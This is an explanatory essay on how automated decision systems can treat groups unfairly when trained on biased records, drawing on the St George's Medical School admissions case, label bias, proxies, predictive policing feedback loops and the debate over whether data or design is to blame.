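# When an algorithm reasons correctly from biased data: where the unfairness comes from and how it is judged

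## How a correct procedure can produce an unfair decision

Algorithmic bias is a persistent tendency of an automated system to treat some people worse than others. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define it more neutrally as a systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact relative to some norm or standard. Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and universities use automated systems to make decisions about people or advise the staff who do, and many of these systems derive their rules from records of past cases. A system can follow its records faithfully and still treat people unfairly, because the records reflect earlier discrimination or measure the wrong thing. Research on the problem grew quickly after 2016, when the news site ProPublica alleged that a program for predicting reoffending was unfair to Black people (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,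 *Algorithmic Fairness*). One of the best-documented cases dates from the 1980s, at a London medical school.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, who helped assess its applications, began writing a program to do the first round of reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants in that round, and about 70 percent of those who reached an interview received an offer. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff judged candidates.

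He wrote the rules by hand. A later inquiry by the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, found that he had watched how the selectors decided for several years and altered his program to match (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). In 1979 the program and the selection panel both graded that year's applicants, and their grades matched 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

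To match the panel that closely, Franglen had included weights that counted against women and applicants the program classed as "non-Caucasian". The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A high score was bad on this scale. According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident in November 1986. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) describes walking past an office where an administrator was entering applications, and asking him to change the details of the one on the screen. With "male" and "Caucasian" filled in, the applicant scored 19 and would get an interview. With "female" and "non-Caucasian", the same applicant scored 37 and would not. The 18-point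 difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which published its findings in February 1988. A minister confirmed in the British Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). In a British Medical Journal editorial, *A blot on the profession*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988, reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database) wrote that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. They added that the program had introduced no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" the bias already in the school's selection.

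Later writers often describe the case as one of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), for example, presents the old admission files as data from which the program learned its rules. According to the Commission, a person worked out the rules and typed them in. The difference matters little for fairness, because in both versions the program was meant to match the panel and did so, without being neutral between applicants. When staff later asked why name and birthplace counted, Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on previous admissions. He was right, but the rules were unfair because they came from that data.

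### Valid reasoning and sound reasoning

Logicians describe this kind of failure by distinguishing validity from soundness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid, but it is unsound because its premises are false, so it gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

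Franglen's program fits the same mould:

- An applicant deserves an interview only if the panel would have chosen that applicant.
- The panel would not have chosen this applicant.
- Therefore this applicant does not deserve an interview.

If both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true too. But the panel marked people down for their names and their sex, so the first premise is false, and the argument is valid but not sound. People who say that a system "reasons soundly" from biased data usually mean only that it reasons validly, so that its conclusion follows from the data whether or not the data are accurate.

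An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the fault is hard to spot from the decisions alone. A fair panel would also have denied interviews to many of the applicants the program rejected. Nobody reading the rejections one at a time could have identified the 60 or so that were wrong. Collier saw the bias because he changed only the sex and race on one application.

The terms "valid" and "sound" apply to predictions only by analogy, because a system that predicts from past cases reasons inductively, not deductively. Logic notes from Texas A&M University explain inductive reasoning as reasoning whose premises are meant to make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. For a prediction, "valid" therefore means that the records support it well. "Sound" also requires the records to be accurate and relevant to what the decision is supposed to depend on.

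A flaw in the logic itself looks different. A housing office, for example, might have a rule that gives each vacant flat to the person who has waited longest. The dates on the waiting list are correct, but a programmer sorts the list in the wrong direction, so the flat goes to the newest applicant. The premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Anyone who works through one case by hand will find the mistake, and fixing it takes one line of code. If a member of staff at St George's had made the same check, working through an application and comparing the result with the panel's, they would usually have found the program correct.

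### How a system learns from past cases

A machine-learning system does automatically what Franglen did by watching his colleagues. Its designers supply training data, the past cases it learns from. Each case has features, which are the system's inputs, and a label, which is the recorded outcome. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a spam filter. The designers start with a million emails, 60 percent of which people have labeled as spam, and the system finds the words, senders and spelling errors that are associated with that label. The finished model can then estimate, for example, a 99 percent chance that a human would label an email with characteristics A, B, C and D as spam.

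A spam model predicts the label an email would be given, which can differ from whether the email really is spam. Spam labels are rarely wrong, but a panel's verdict on an applicant can be badly wrong. Even where the label records an event, such as a loan repaid or an arrest made, somebody had to choose that event as the one to predict.

"Finding" the pattern means making the error on past cases as small as possible. Write xᵢ for the features of the i-th past case, yᵢ for its label (1 for an interview, 0 for none) and f for the rule that turns features into a prediction. One common method chooses the f that minimises the average squared error over the n cases:

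(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

A model minimizes its average squared error by predicting, for each combination of features, the average label of the past cases that share it. Suppose 200 past applicants had the same grades and were equally able, and the panel interviewed 60 of the 100 with European names and 40 of the 100 with other names. A rule that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.25. A rule that predicts 0.6 for applicants with European names and 0.4 for the rest reduces the error to 0.24, so training produces the second rule. The system learns to prefer European names, although nobody told it to, because that preference fits the panel's past decisions better.

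*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives the general form of this result. Suppose the recorded label is Y + B, where Y is the true label and B is a distortion that depends only on a person's group, usually called label bias. An algorithm that estimates the recorded label perfectly then returns the expected value of Y + B, given the information it has about the person. More data or a better algorithm will bring the estimate closer to Y + B, but no closer to Y. How much of B enters the estimate depends on how well the features predict the person's group, as surname and birthplace did at St George's.

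As Fazelpour and Danks describe, developers' standard check is to fit a model on one portion of the data and measure its performance on a portion it has not seen, the test set. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it does not catch a bias that runs through all the records, because the test set has the same bias. If the same panel judged another 200 applicants in the same proportions, the rule that prefers European names would again have an error of 0.24 and the even-handed rule 0.25, so the biased rule would score better. The 1979 trial at St George's was a test of this sort, with new applicants and the old panel, and 90 to 95 percent was a very good score.

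Tests for unfairness can fail for the same reason. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that many popular fairness measures rely on the "true" labels in the test data and assume they are accurate. Researchers often concede that the labels might be biased but seldom measure whether they are. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an experiment on image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of a picture belong to an object. The experimenters corrupted the labels on purpose, so they could score the models against both the corrupted labels and the clean ones. When they raised the level of corruption from 50 to 75 percent on a set of face photographs, the accuracy gap between groups appeared to narrow from 11.4 to 10.0 percent when measured against the corrupted labels, but it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percent when measured against the clean ones. The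 paper calls this the "biased ruler effect" and warns that trying to close the visible gap could widen the real one. Ordinary developers have only the corrupted labels, so they can end up making what *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls "a false claim of fairness" about their model.

To see the bias in a set of labels, one needs labels from another source to compare them with. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used data on 856 school students that recorded both how human judges guessed each student would do and how the student actually did. They trained models on the guesses and scored them against the actual results, which they assume to be far less biased, though not free of bias. They acknowledge that datasets with both kinds of label are rare and often small. A medical school cannot easily make one, because it has no record of how rejected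 applicants would have done as students.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Most arguments about whether a system is biased come down to a few fractions, which all come from one small table. Suppose a court uses a system to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. It flags 50 out of 100 people, all 100 go free, and two years later the records look like this:

| | Arrested again | Not arrested again | Total |
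|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The system was right about 74 of the 100 people, 32 it flagged and 42 it did not, and wrong about the other 26. The base rate, the share of the whole group recorded as having the outcome, is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who were wrongly flagged, is 18 out of 60, or 30 percent. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome who were missed, is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is 32 out of 50, or 64 percent.

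The rates differ mostly in their denominators, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mistakenly defines the false positive rate as a share of the people flagged. That would give 18 out of 50, or 36 percent, which is just 100 percent minus the positive predictive value. The distinction matters because a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know the chance that the system will flag him anyway (30 percent), while a judge with a flagged defendant in front of her wants to know how often the flag is right (64 percent).

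All four figures depend on the accuracy of the records. Suppose that 8 of the 32 people in the top left cell had committed no crime, that police arrested them because of heavier patrols in their neighbourhoods, and that every other entry is correct. Measured against actual crime, the base rate falls from 40 to 32 percent. The false positive rate rises to 26 out of 68, about 38 percent, and the false negative rate to 8 out of 32, or 25 percent. The positive predictive value drops to 24 out of 50, or 48 percent, so more than half of the flags are wrong. The system's decisions are the same as before, and the court, which has only the arrest records, would still quote the first set of figures.

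### Two separate disputes

Fazelpour and Danks define bias as deviation from a standard. By that definition, the program at St George's had hardly any bias measured against the panel's own decisions, but a good deal measured against equal treatment of equal applications. People who disagree about a case like this may disagree about where the fault lies or about which measure would show that there is one, and settling one of these questions doesn't settle the other.

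The main candidates for where the fault lies are the data and the design of the system, including the choice of target, which is the quantity designers decide to predict. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates this question from who is to blame, since coders with good intentions can build a biased model. Her plainest example involves no machine learning and no false records. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area sorted pupils into online classes by alphabetical order, then could not hire teachers fast enough. The classes at the end of the alphabet waited longest, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson had once supervised an exam where the same kind of sorting put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, nearly all of them Asian. It harmed nobody, because every hall had the same desks and paper. The names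 were accurate and the sorting was correct in both cases, but the school boards' sorting caused harm because it also determined who got scarce teachers first.

The other dispute is about how to measure fairness. It can mean that a given score corresponds to the same recorded rate of the outcome in every group (calibration), that the false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group (equalized odds), or that the system selects or flags the same share of every group (demographic parity). The choice of measure can determine whether anyone notices a problem. Judged by its student body, St George's looked better than most of its rivals. Lowry and Macpherson reported that 12 percent of its students had non-European names, against 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that 37 percent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in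 through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places once exam results are out, compared with 11 percent of Caucasians. Candidates whom the program had marked down got the grades and entered that way, so the enrolment figures did not show what had happened at the interview stage.

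## The view that the fault lies in the data

Many researchers think that when a system treats people unfairly, the fault usually lies in the records it learned from. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a widely cited article on American employment law, Barocas and Selbst (2016) write that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". They argue that data carries past prejudice into new decisions, almost always without any programmer intending it. In *Smart Data Portfolios*, Yalta and Yalta (2026) likewise read the research as showing that many failures people blame on algorithms began with how training data was chosen and managed.

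The argument for this view is that changing the records a model is trained on affects the gap between groups much more than changing the method does, so the records are the cause. If several different models are trained on a biased employer's records and all are accurate, they will show about the same gap, because they are all estimating the same recorded averages. If one of those models is instead trained on the records of an employer who judged everybody fairly, the gap that came from the prejudice disappears.

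Mayson, a law professor who writes about risk scores in criminal courts, partly supports this view in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), but she blames prediction itself rather than the data. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past, because if an event happened more often to one group in the data, an accurate model will predict it more often for that group. She doesn't blame the data because a gap between groups in the records can have two origins. It may be a distortion, as when police arrest black people more often than white people who commit the same offence at the same rate. Or the event may really have happened more often in one group, which she attributes to poverty and segregation, not to any innate tendency. Cleaning the data can remove only the distortion, so the view that the fault lies in the data is strongest where the records are wrong or incomplete.

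### Label bias

Suppose a company has two equally able groups of 1,000 employees, each with 500 competent people. Managers rated 90 percent of the competent people in the first group as good, but only 60 percent of those in the second, and they never gave a good rating to anyone incompetent. The personnel files therefore list 450 employees as good in the first group and 300 in the second. The company trains a model on these files, and it accurately predicts good ratings for 45 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second.

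The model passes every accuracy test against the files, and it would do just as well on new cases that the same people had judged, as in the 1979 trial at St George's.

The harm can grow once the company acts on the predictions. Suppose the features include a skills test that identifies competent people perfectly. The model gives a competent person in the first group a 90 percent chance of a good rating, and an equally competent person in the second group a 60 percent chance. If the company promotes everyone above 70 percent, it promotes all 500 competent people in the first group and nobody in the second, even though the managers had given good ratings to 300 of the competent people in the second group.

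The same files would make a fair decision look unfair. If the company somehow promoted exactly the 1,000 competent people, an auditor would find that 90 percent of those promoted from the first group had good ratings, compared with 60 percent from the second. Working only from the files, the auditor would conclude that the company had held the second group to a lower standard.

Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, that a computer cannot detect that an employer underrated its disabled workers, so it has to treat the training examples as true.

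### Missing outcomes and missing people

Data can also mislead when every recorded outcome is true, because other outcomes are missing. A bank finds out whether somebody repays a loan only if it lends the money, and a court finds out whether a defendant commits a crime on bail only if a judge releases him. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels, after *The selective labels problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. St George's had the same gap because it never saw how rejected applicants would have done.

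Suppose 100 white defendants have identical files. Judges release the 60 whose families came to court, a fact the files don't record, and police later arrest 6 of them again. Police would also have arrested 16 of the 40 who stayed in jail, if they had been released. The true risk for a person with this file is therefore 22 percent, but a model can learn only from the 60 who went free, so it predicts 10 percent. Suppose also that 100 black defendants have the same file and the same true risk, but judges ignore their families and in effect release them at random. The model will correctly put their risk at 22 percent. Although every entry in the data is accurate, the model rates black defendants as more than twice as dangerous as equally dangerous white defendants.

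Under-representation is a shortage of cases from one group. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst say it can arise because an employer turned a group away in the past or never tried to recruit from it, or because some people have less access to the technology that generates the records. Their example is a firm where a small number of older employees do well for different reasons from the younger majority. Suppose the firm has 900 younger employees and 100 older ones, and every rating is correct. A rule based on certificates classifies 90 percent of the younger staff correctly but only 50 percent of the older staff. A rule based on years of experience classifies 60 percent of the younger staff correctly and 90 percent of the older staff. The first rule is right for 86 percent of all employees and the second for 63 percent, so training would select the first, even though it is no better than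 chance for older staff.

Mayson cites a researcher who found that COMPAS, the risk-scoring program that ProPublica criticised, was significantly less accurate for Hispanic defendants than for white ones by several measures. The researcher suggested that the small number of Hispanic defendants might be the reason. Under-representation is easier to repair than label bias because collecting more cases from the smaller group helps, though it helps less when the records lack detail. Barocas and Selbst point out that employers give great weight to the reputation of a candidate's university, and that capable people from disadvantaged groups are less likely to have attended a famous one. Finding the skilled candidates among them takes more information per person, and employers may decide that collecting it costs too much.

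### Why deleting the protected characteristic fails

The obvious remedy for label bias is to remove race or sex from the features, which works if nothing else in the data reveals a person's group. In the company with the biased managers, a model given only skills test results would predict a 75 percent chance of a good rating for every competent person, the average of 90 and 60. That is above the 70 percent bar, so the company would promote all 1,000 of them.

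Real data nearly always contain proxies, recorded information that stands in for something else. Suppose the files include postcodes, and postcode correctly indicates the group of 90 percent of the competent employees. The model now gives competent people an 87 percent chance if they live in a typical first-group postcode and a 63 percent chance if they live in a typical second-group one. The company promotes 450 competent people from the first group and 50 from the second. Deleting group membership from the files has raised the second group's promotions from none to 50 out of 500, but 50 people in the first group lose theirs because of where they live.

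Amazon had this problem with a hiring tool that it later abandoned. According to the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project, a team began work in 2014 on programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. It built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of resumes sent to the company, mostly by men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software jobs were not neutral between men and women. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' resumes. Engineers edited the programs to treat these specific terms neutrally,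 but could not be sure the models would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin gives no figures for how much women's scores fell, and his sources said the tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is also unclear which defect was to blame. The defect was label bias if the models learned from past hiring decisions, or under-representation if they learned what a typical resume looked like from a pile that came mostly from men. Either way, the problem came from the resumes, and removing words one at a time could not be relied on to fix it. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of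 Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that this will happen generally, because a system denied the obvious proxies will find less obvious ones.

Deleting race from the data can even make matters worse. Mayson was once a public defender in New Orleans, where police constantly arrested black men for trivial things and rarely arrested white men. Three past arrests were therefore weak evidence of risk for a black man but strong evidence for a white man. A model without data on race must give three arrests the same weight for both, so it overstates the black man's risk and understates the white man's. In Mayson's view, taking race into account in such a case would make the model both more accurate and fairer. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission faced the same problem and dropped past arrests from its risk tool, relying on convictions instead, although this made the tool less accurate.

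Designers who want to remove proxies must also decide which features count as proxies. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv left distance out because neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but that other companies used it to make the same prediction. They say there is no obvious way to determine how strongly a feature must correlate with race before it is worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

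*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test that detects proxies for group membership but doesn't show whether using them is justified. For each decision, the tester calculates how much every feature raised or lowered the score, then trains a second model to guess the person's group from those contributions alone. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if it selects the same share of each. But a nursing qualification could produce a positive result simply because more women than men have one, even though a hospital has good reason to ask for it.

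### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Researchers have studied biased records most closely in policing and the courts. Mayson explains that most risk scores meant to predict crime predict arrest instead, because nobody has a list of who committed crimes. According to the FBI figures she cites, police made arrests for 45.6 percent of the violent offences and 17.6 percent of the property offences recorded nationwide in 2017. That year the arrest rate for black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery it was about seven times as high.

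These figures don't show how much of the gap is distortion. For marijuana arrests, much of it clearly is, because black and white people use the drug at about the same rate but police have arrested black people for it far more often. Violent crime is harder to judge. Mayson cites Skeem and Lowenkamp, who hold that arrests for violence reflect real differences in offending, but she declines to take a side.

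Fogliato and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). They used police records of violent incidents from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016 to compare how often incidents with white and with black offenders led to an arrest. The size and direction of the racial gap depended on the circumstances of the crime, and arrest rates varied widely between places and types of offence. So arrest is a flawed measure even for violence, and because the flaw does not always work against the same group, discounting all of one group's arrests by the same amount would not correct it. The study covers only incidents that the police knew about. In an earlier paper, *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato and two co-authors asked how biased the labels would have to be to overturn a finding about whether a risk score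 is fair. In two criminal justice datasets, even a small bias could put the finding in doubt.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime with an independent estimate of drug use. They built a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California, and used a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people used illegal drugs in each small square of the map. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but the police department's 2010 drug arrests were concentrated in two areas with mostly non-white and poor residents, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

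Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that forecasts where crime will happen. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral. For each day of 2011, it marked the squares with the highest predicted drug crime for extra patrols. Black people would have been targeted at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at one and a half times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same across these groups and, according to the American Mathematical Society, slightly higher for white people, at just over 15 percent. The algorithm had no information about race, but location served as a proxy for it.

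PredPol answered that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair objection to treating the study as a description of PredPol's business, but PredPol also conceded the main point by leaving out a type of record it thought was biased. Other critics said that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports, and that the article had simplified the wording for general readers.

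In 2018 PredPol's founders published a study using data from Los Angeles. They found, as The Markup (2021) reports, that police arrested people of colour at about the same overall rate whether the software or human analysts had chosen where to patrol. The founders meant this as a defence of the software, but one would also expect this result if the fault lay in the records, since analysts often work from the same ones.

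### Feedback from decisions into new data

Biased records can produce more biased records. If a model sends police to a neighbourhood, they will find crimes there that they would otherwise have missed, and those crimes go into the next day's data. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20 percent to the recorded crimes in every square the algorithm had marked, then running it again for the following day. Over the year, the gap between the predicted crime rate in the marked squares and the rate elsewhere kept growing. They assumed the 20 percent rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows that this feedback loop can occur but not how fast it would run in a real city.

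Ensign and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), using an urn model. For example, the urn might start with 6 red balls and 4 black balls, representing past crimes in neighbourhoods A and B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour; otherwise they leave the urn unchanged.

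Suppose first that a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either place. The fair division of patrols is then half and half, but A's share stays at 60 percent on average, however long the process runs, because the records began with two more crimes in A than in B and the procedure never corrects for that difference.

In any single run, the share drifts for a while and then settles at a level that depends on luck. A has about a three-in-four chance of ending up with more than half the patrols.

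Now suppose that patrols find a crime on 11 percent of days in A and on 10 percent in B. If p is A's current share of the balls, the urn gains on average 0.11p red balls a day and 0.10(1 − p) black ones. The ratio of new red balls to new black ones is therefore always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so A's share climbs towards 100 percent. In the long run A gets practically every patrol, although patrols there find crime only a tenth more often than in B.

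Ensign and colleagues correct for the loop by giving less weight to the discoveries that the police were most likely to make. When a patrol finds a crime in A, they add a red ball only with probability 1 − p, and when it finds one in B, they add a black ball only with probability p. The daily gains become 0.11p(1 − p) and 0.10p(1 − p), and the urn settles at 11 red balls for every 10 black. They also found that including crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the patrol went, weakens the runaway effect but does not remove it. The model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, discoveries should fall where police go most often, which would work against the loop.

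### Finding out the true outcomes

The main difficulty for this view is showing that the data are wrong, since true outcomes are rarely recorded. The company's files contain 450 good ratings in one group and 300 in the other. Those totals are consistent with prejudiced managers rating two equally able groups. They are equally consistent with unprejudiced managers who recognise 90 percent of competent people in both groups, if the second group has only about 333 competent people, so nobody can tell from the files alone which explanation is true.

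Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, get round this by assuming that the true labels meet some chosen standard of fairness, such as the same share of positive labels in every group, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. If the groups really differ, the method will correct an error that doesn't exist. Mayson makes the same objection to adjusting arrest data without knowing the real rates of offending, saying the result reflects "neither the data nor any demonstrable reality".

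The alternative is to collect new evidence. The company could pick 200 people at random from each group and have outsiders assess their work without knowing who did it. If the groups are equally able, about 100 people in each sample will be competent. If the files are right, the numbers will be about 100 in one sample and 67 in the other. To deal with selective labels, a bank could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse and see who repays. Courts can hardly release defendants at random when a judge thinks they are dangerous, but Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial substitute in the differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. Researchers can remove from the first judge's 90 the 10 whom the model rates as riskiest and count how many of the remaining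 80 reoffended. Those outcomes are all on record and can be compared directly with the outcomes for the stricter judge's 80. The method gives no information about the 10 whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

Independent surveys have weaknesses too. People may hide their drug use from an interviewer, and Lum and Isaac had to apply national figures to one city. They argue that drug users have far more reason to hide from the police than from health officials, who cannot arrest them. Later outcomes, such as the exam results that Defrance and colleagues compared with judges' guesses, help only when they come from a different source. If the same managers rate employees again after promotion, the new ratings may reflect the same prejudice.

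*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* proposes a way to look for label bias without any clean labels. The auditor trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and flags the places where the model confidently contradicts the label. A contradiction counts as confident if the model gives the other answer a probability at least as high as the average it gives that answer in cases labelled with it. The auditor then compares how often this happens in each group. According to the paper, the results are only estimates and may reflect systematic errors in the model.

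The method can fail badly on the company's files, which contain 250 competent people without a good rating, 50 in the first group and 200 in the second. A model that can tell the groups apart gives the 50 a 90 percent chance of a good rating and the 200 a 60 percent chance. The average chance among people who do have good ratings is 78 percent, so the method flags the 50 and misses all 200, which makes the first group's ratings look like the faulty ones. The method would flag all 250 if the model could not tell the groups apart.

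Mayson draws a stricter conclusion for the courts. She argues that if the risk that matters is serious crime, and no available data fairly represent how often each group commits it, then nobody has a basis for predicting it. She does not accept predicting "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. She applies this to judges as well as algorithms, since a judge's sense of who is dangerous also comes from the past.

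## The view that the fault lies in the design of the system

Mayson objects to the decision to predict "any arrest". A court with the same flawed records could predict convictions for violent crime instead, or predict nothing. Some researchers think unfairness in these systems usually comes from decisions like this one. They argue that blaming the data hides the choices people made about what to predict, which features to use, how to train the model and which finished model to keep. One can test this by changing one of those choices while keeping the records the same. If the gap between groups changes, the records alone did not produce it.

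Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, describes the idea that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset as "a surprisingly sticky belief". She argues that some designs do less harm than others, and that changing the design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. A later paper, *Bias in the Machine?*, explains why she doubts that better data is enough. Designers would have to know in advance which characteristics will matter and have complete, reliable labels for them, and they rarely do.

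### The 2020 dispute

The belief that Hooker criticises had caused a public quarrel the year before, in June 2020. PULSE, a program from Duke University, takes a blurred photograph of a face and generates a sharp one to match. When somebody gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the program had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

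The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange, in which the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun said he had meant only this one program. He listed five causes of bias in general: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function (the quantity that training tries to minimize or maximize) and the way people deploy the system. But he maintained that data had become the main cause. Engineers used to design features by hand, which let in their own assumptions, whereas modern networks learn features from raw inputs such as pixels. He wrote that choosing one general-purpose network over another would not make a system "intrinsically biased towards people of certain types". He said the most efficient remedy was to show the network equal numbers of examples from each category during training.

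Maxim Raginsky, another researcher, called this a bold assertion that needed proof. He said that what a network learns depends on its architecture, data, training algorithm and objective together, and he saw no reason why bias should be an exception. Alex Rubinsteyn replied that equalising the categories was itself an algorithmic choice. By the end of the month, LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter (Synced, 2020).

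PULSE's creators also blamed unbalanced data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that after they retrained it on more diverse faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent. The remaining errors could be due to the new data, the design or both.

### Dividing a gap between its causes

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) offer a way to work out how much each cause contributes. They point out that "the algorithm" usually means two programs. The screener gives each applicant a score, and the trainer builds the screener from data. The people who set up the trainer decide which outcome it should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it learns from.

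Their appendix considers an advantaged and a disadvantaged group of applicants. Write x for everything there is to know about an applicant, p(x) for the share of the advantaged group with description x, and q(x) for the share of the disadvantaged group. For any quantity v, the gap between the groups is

D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x)

which is just the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's. Four quantities matter:

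- f(x) is the applicant's true productivity.
- g(x) is the outcome measure that the designers use in its place.
- h(r(x)), or h∘r, is the rule the designers are aiming for, which predicts g from r(x), the limited information the system receives.
- t(r(x)), or t∘r, is the rule that training actually produces, and so the applicant's score.

The gap in scores then splits as follows:

D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

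The first term is structural disadvantage, a real difference in productivity that existed before anyone built the system. The other three are the biases added by the outcome measure, the choice of inputs and the training procedure. The equation always holds because everything on the right cancels except D(t∘r).

Suppose a company receives equal numbers of applications from the two groups. In normal working hours, a skilled worker produces 80 units a week and an unskilled one 40. Because of better schools, 60 percent of the advantaged group are skilled, compared with 50 percent of the other group, so their average outputs are 64 and 60 units. The company cares about output in normal hours, but its records include overtime, which adds 10 units for anyone with free evenings. In the advantaged group, 80 percent have free evenings, compared with 40 percent of the other group, so the recorded averages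 are 72 and 64.

The system sees only whether an applicant has a degree. Seventy-five percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second have one. Average recorded output is 78 for people with degrees and 58 for people without. A perfect rule would predict those two numbers, but the company trains the system on a small sample, so it predicts 80 and 56 instead.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap |
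|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity (f) | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| Recorded output (g) | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Ideal prediction from degrees (h∘r) | 73 | 63 | 10 |
| Actual score (t∘r) | 74 | 62 | 12 |

Of the 12-point gap in scores, 4 points come from structural disadvantage, 4 from counting overtime, 2 from looking only at degrees and 2 from training. A choice that narrows the gap contributes a negative number of points.

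The parts always add up to the whole gap, but their sizes depend on the order of calculation. Suppose that people with degrees produce 71 units on average in normal hours, and people without produce 53. If the company had left out overtime but still looked only at degrees, the gap would have been 9. If we start from the true gap of 4 and add the effect of the choice of inputs first, that choice accounts for 5 points and the outcome measure for only 1. Kleinberg and colleagues take the outcome measure first, but either order is mathematically valid. A court or regulator should therefore be wary of a claim that a particular choice caused a particular share of a gap.

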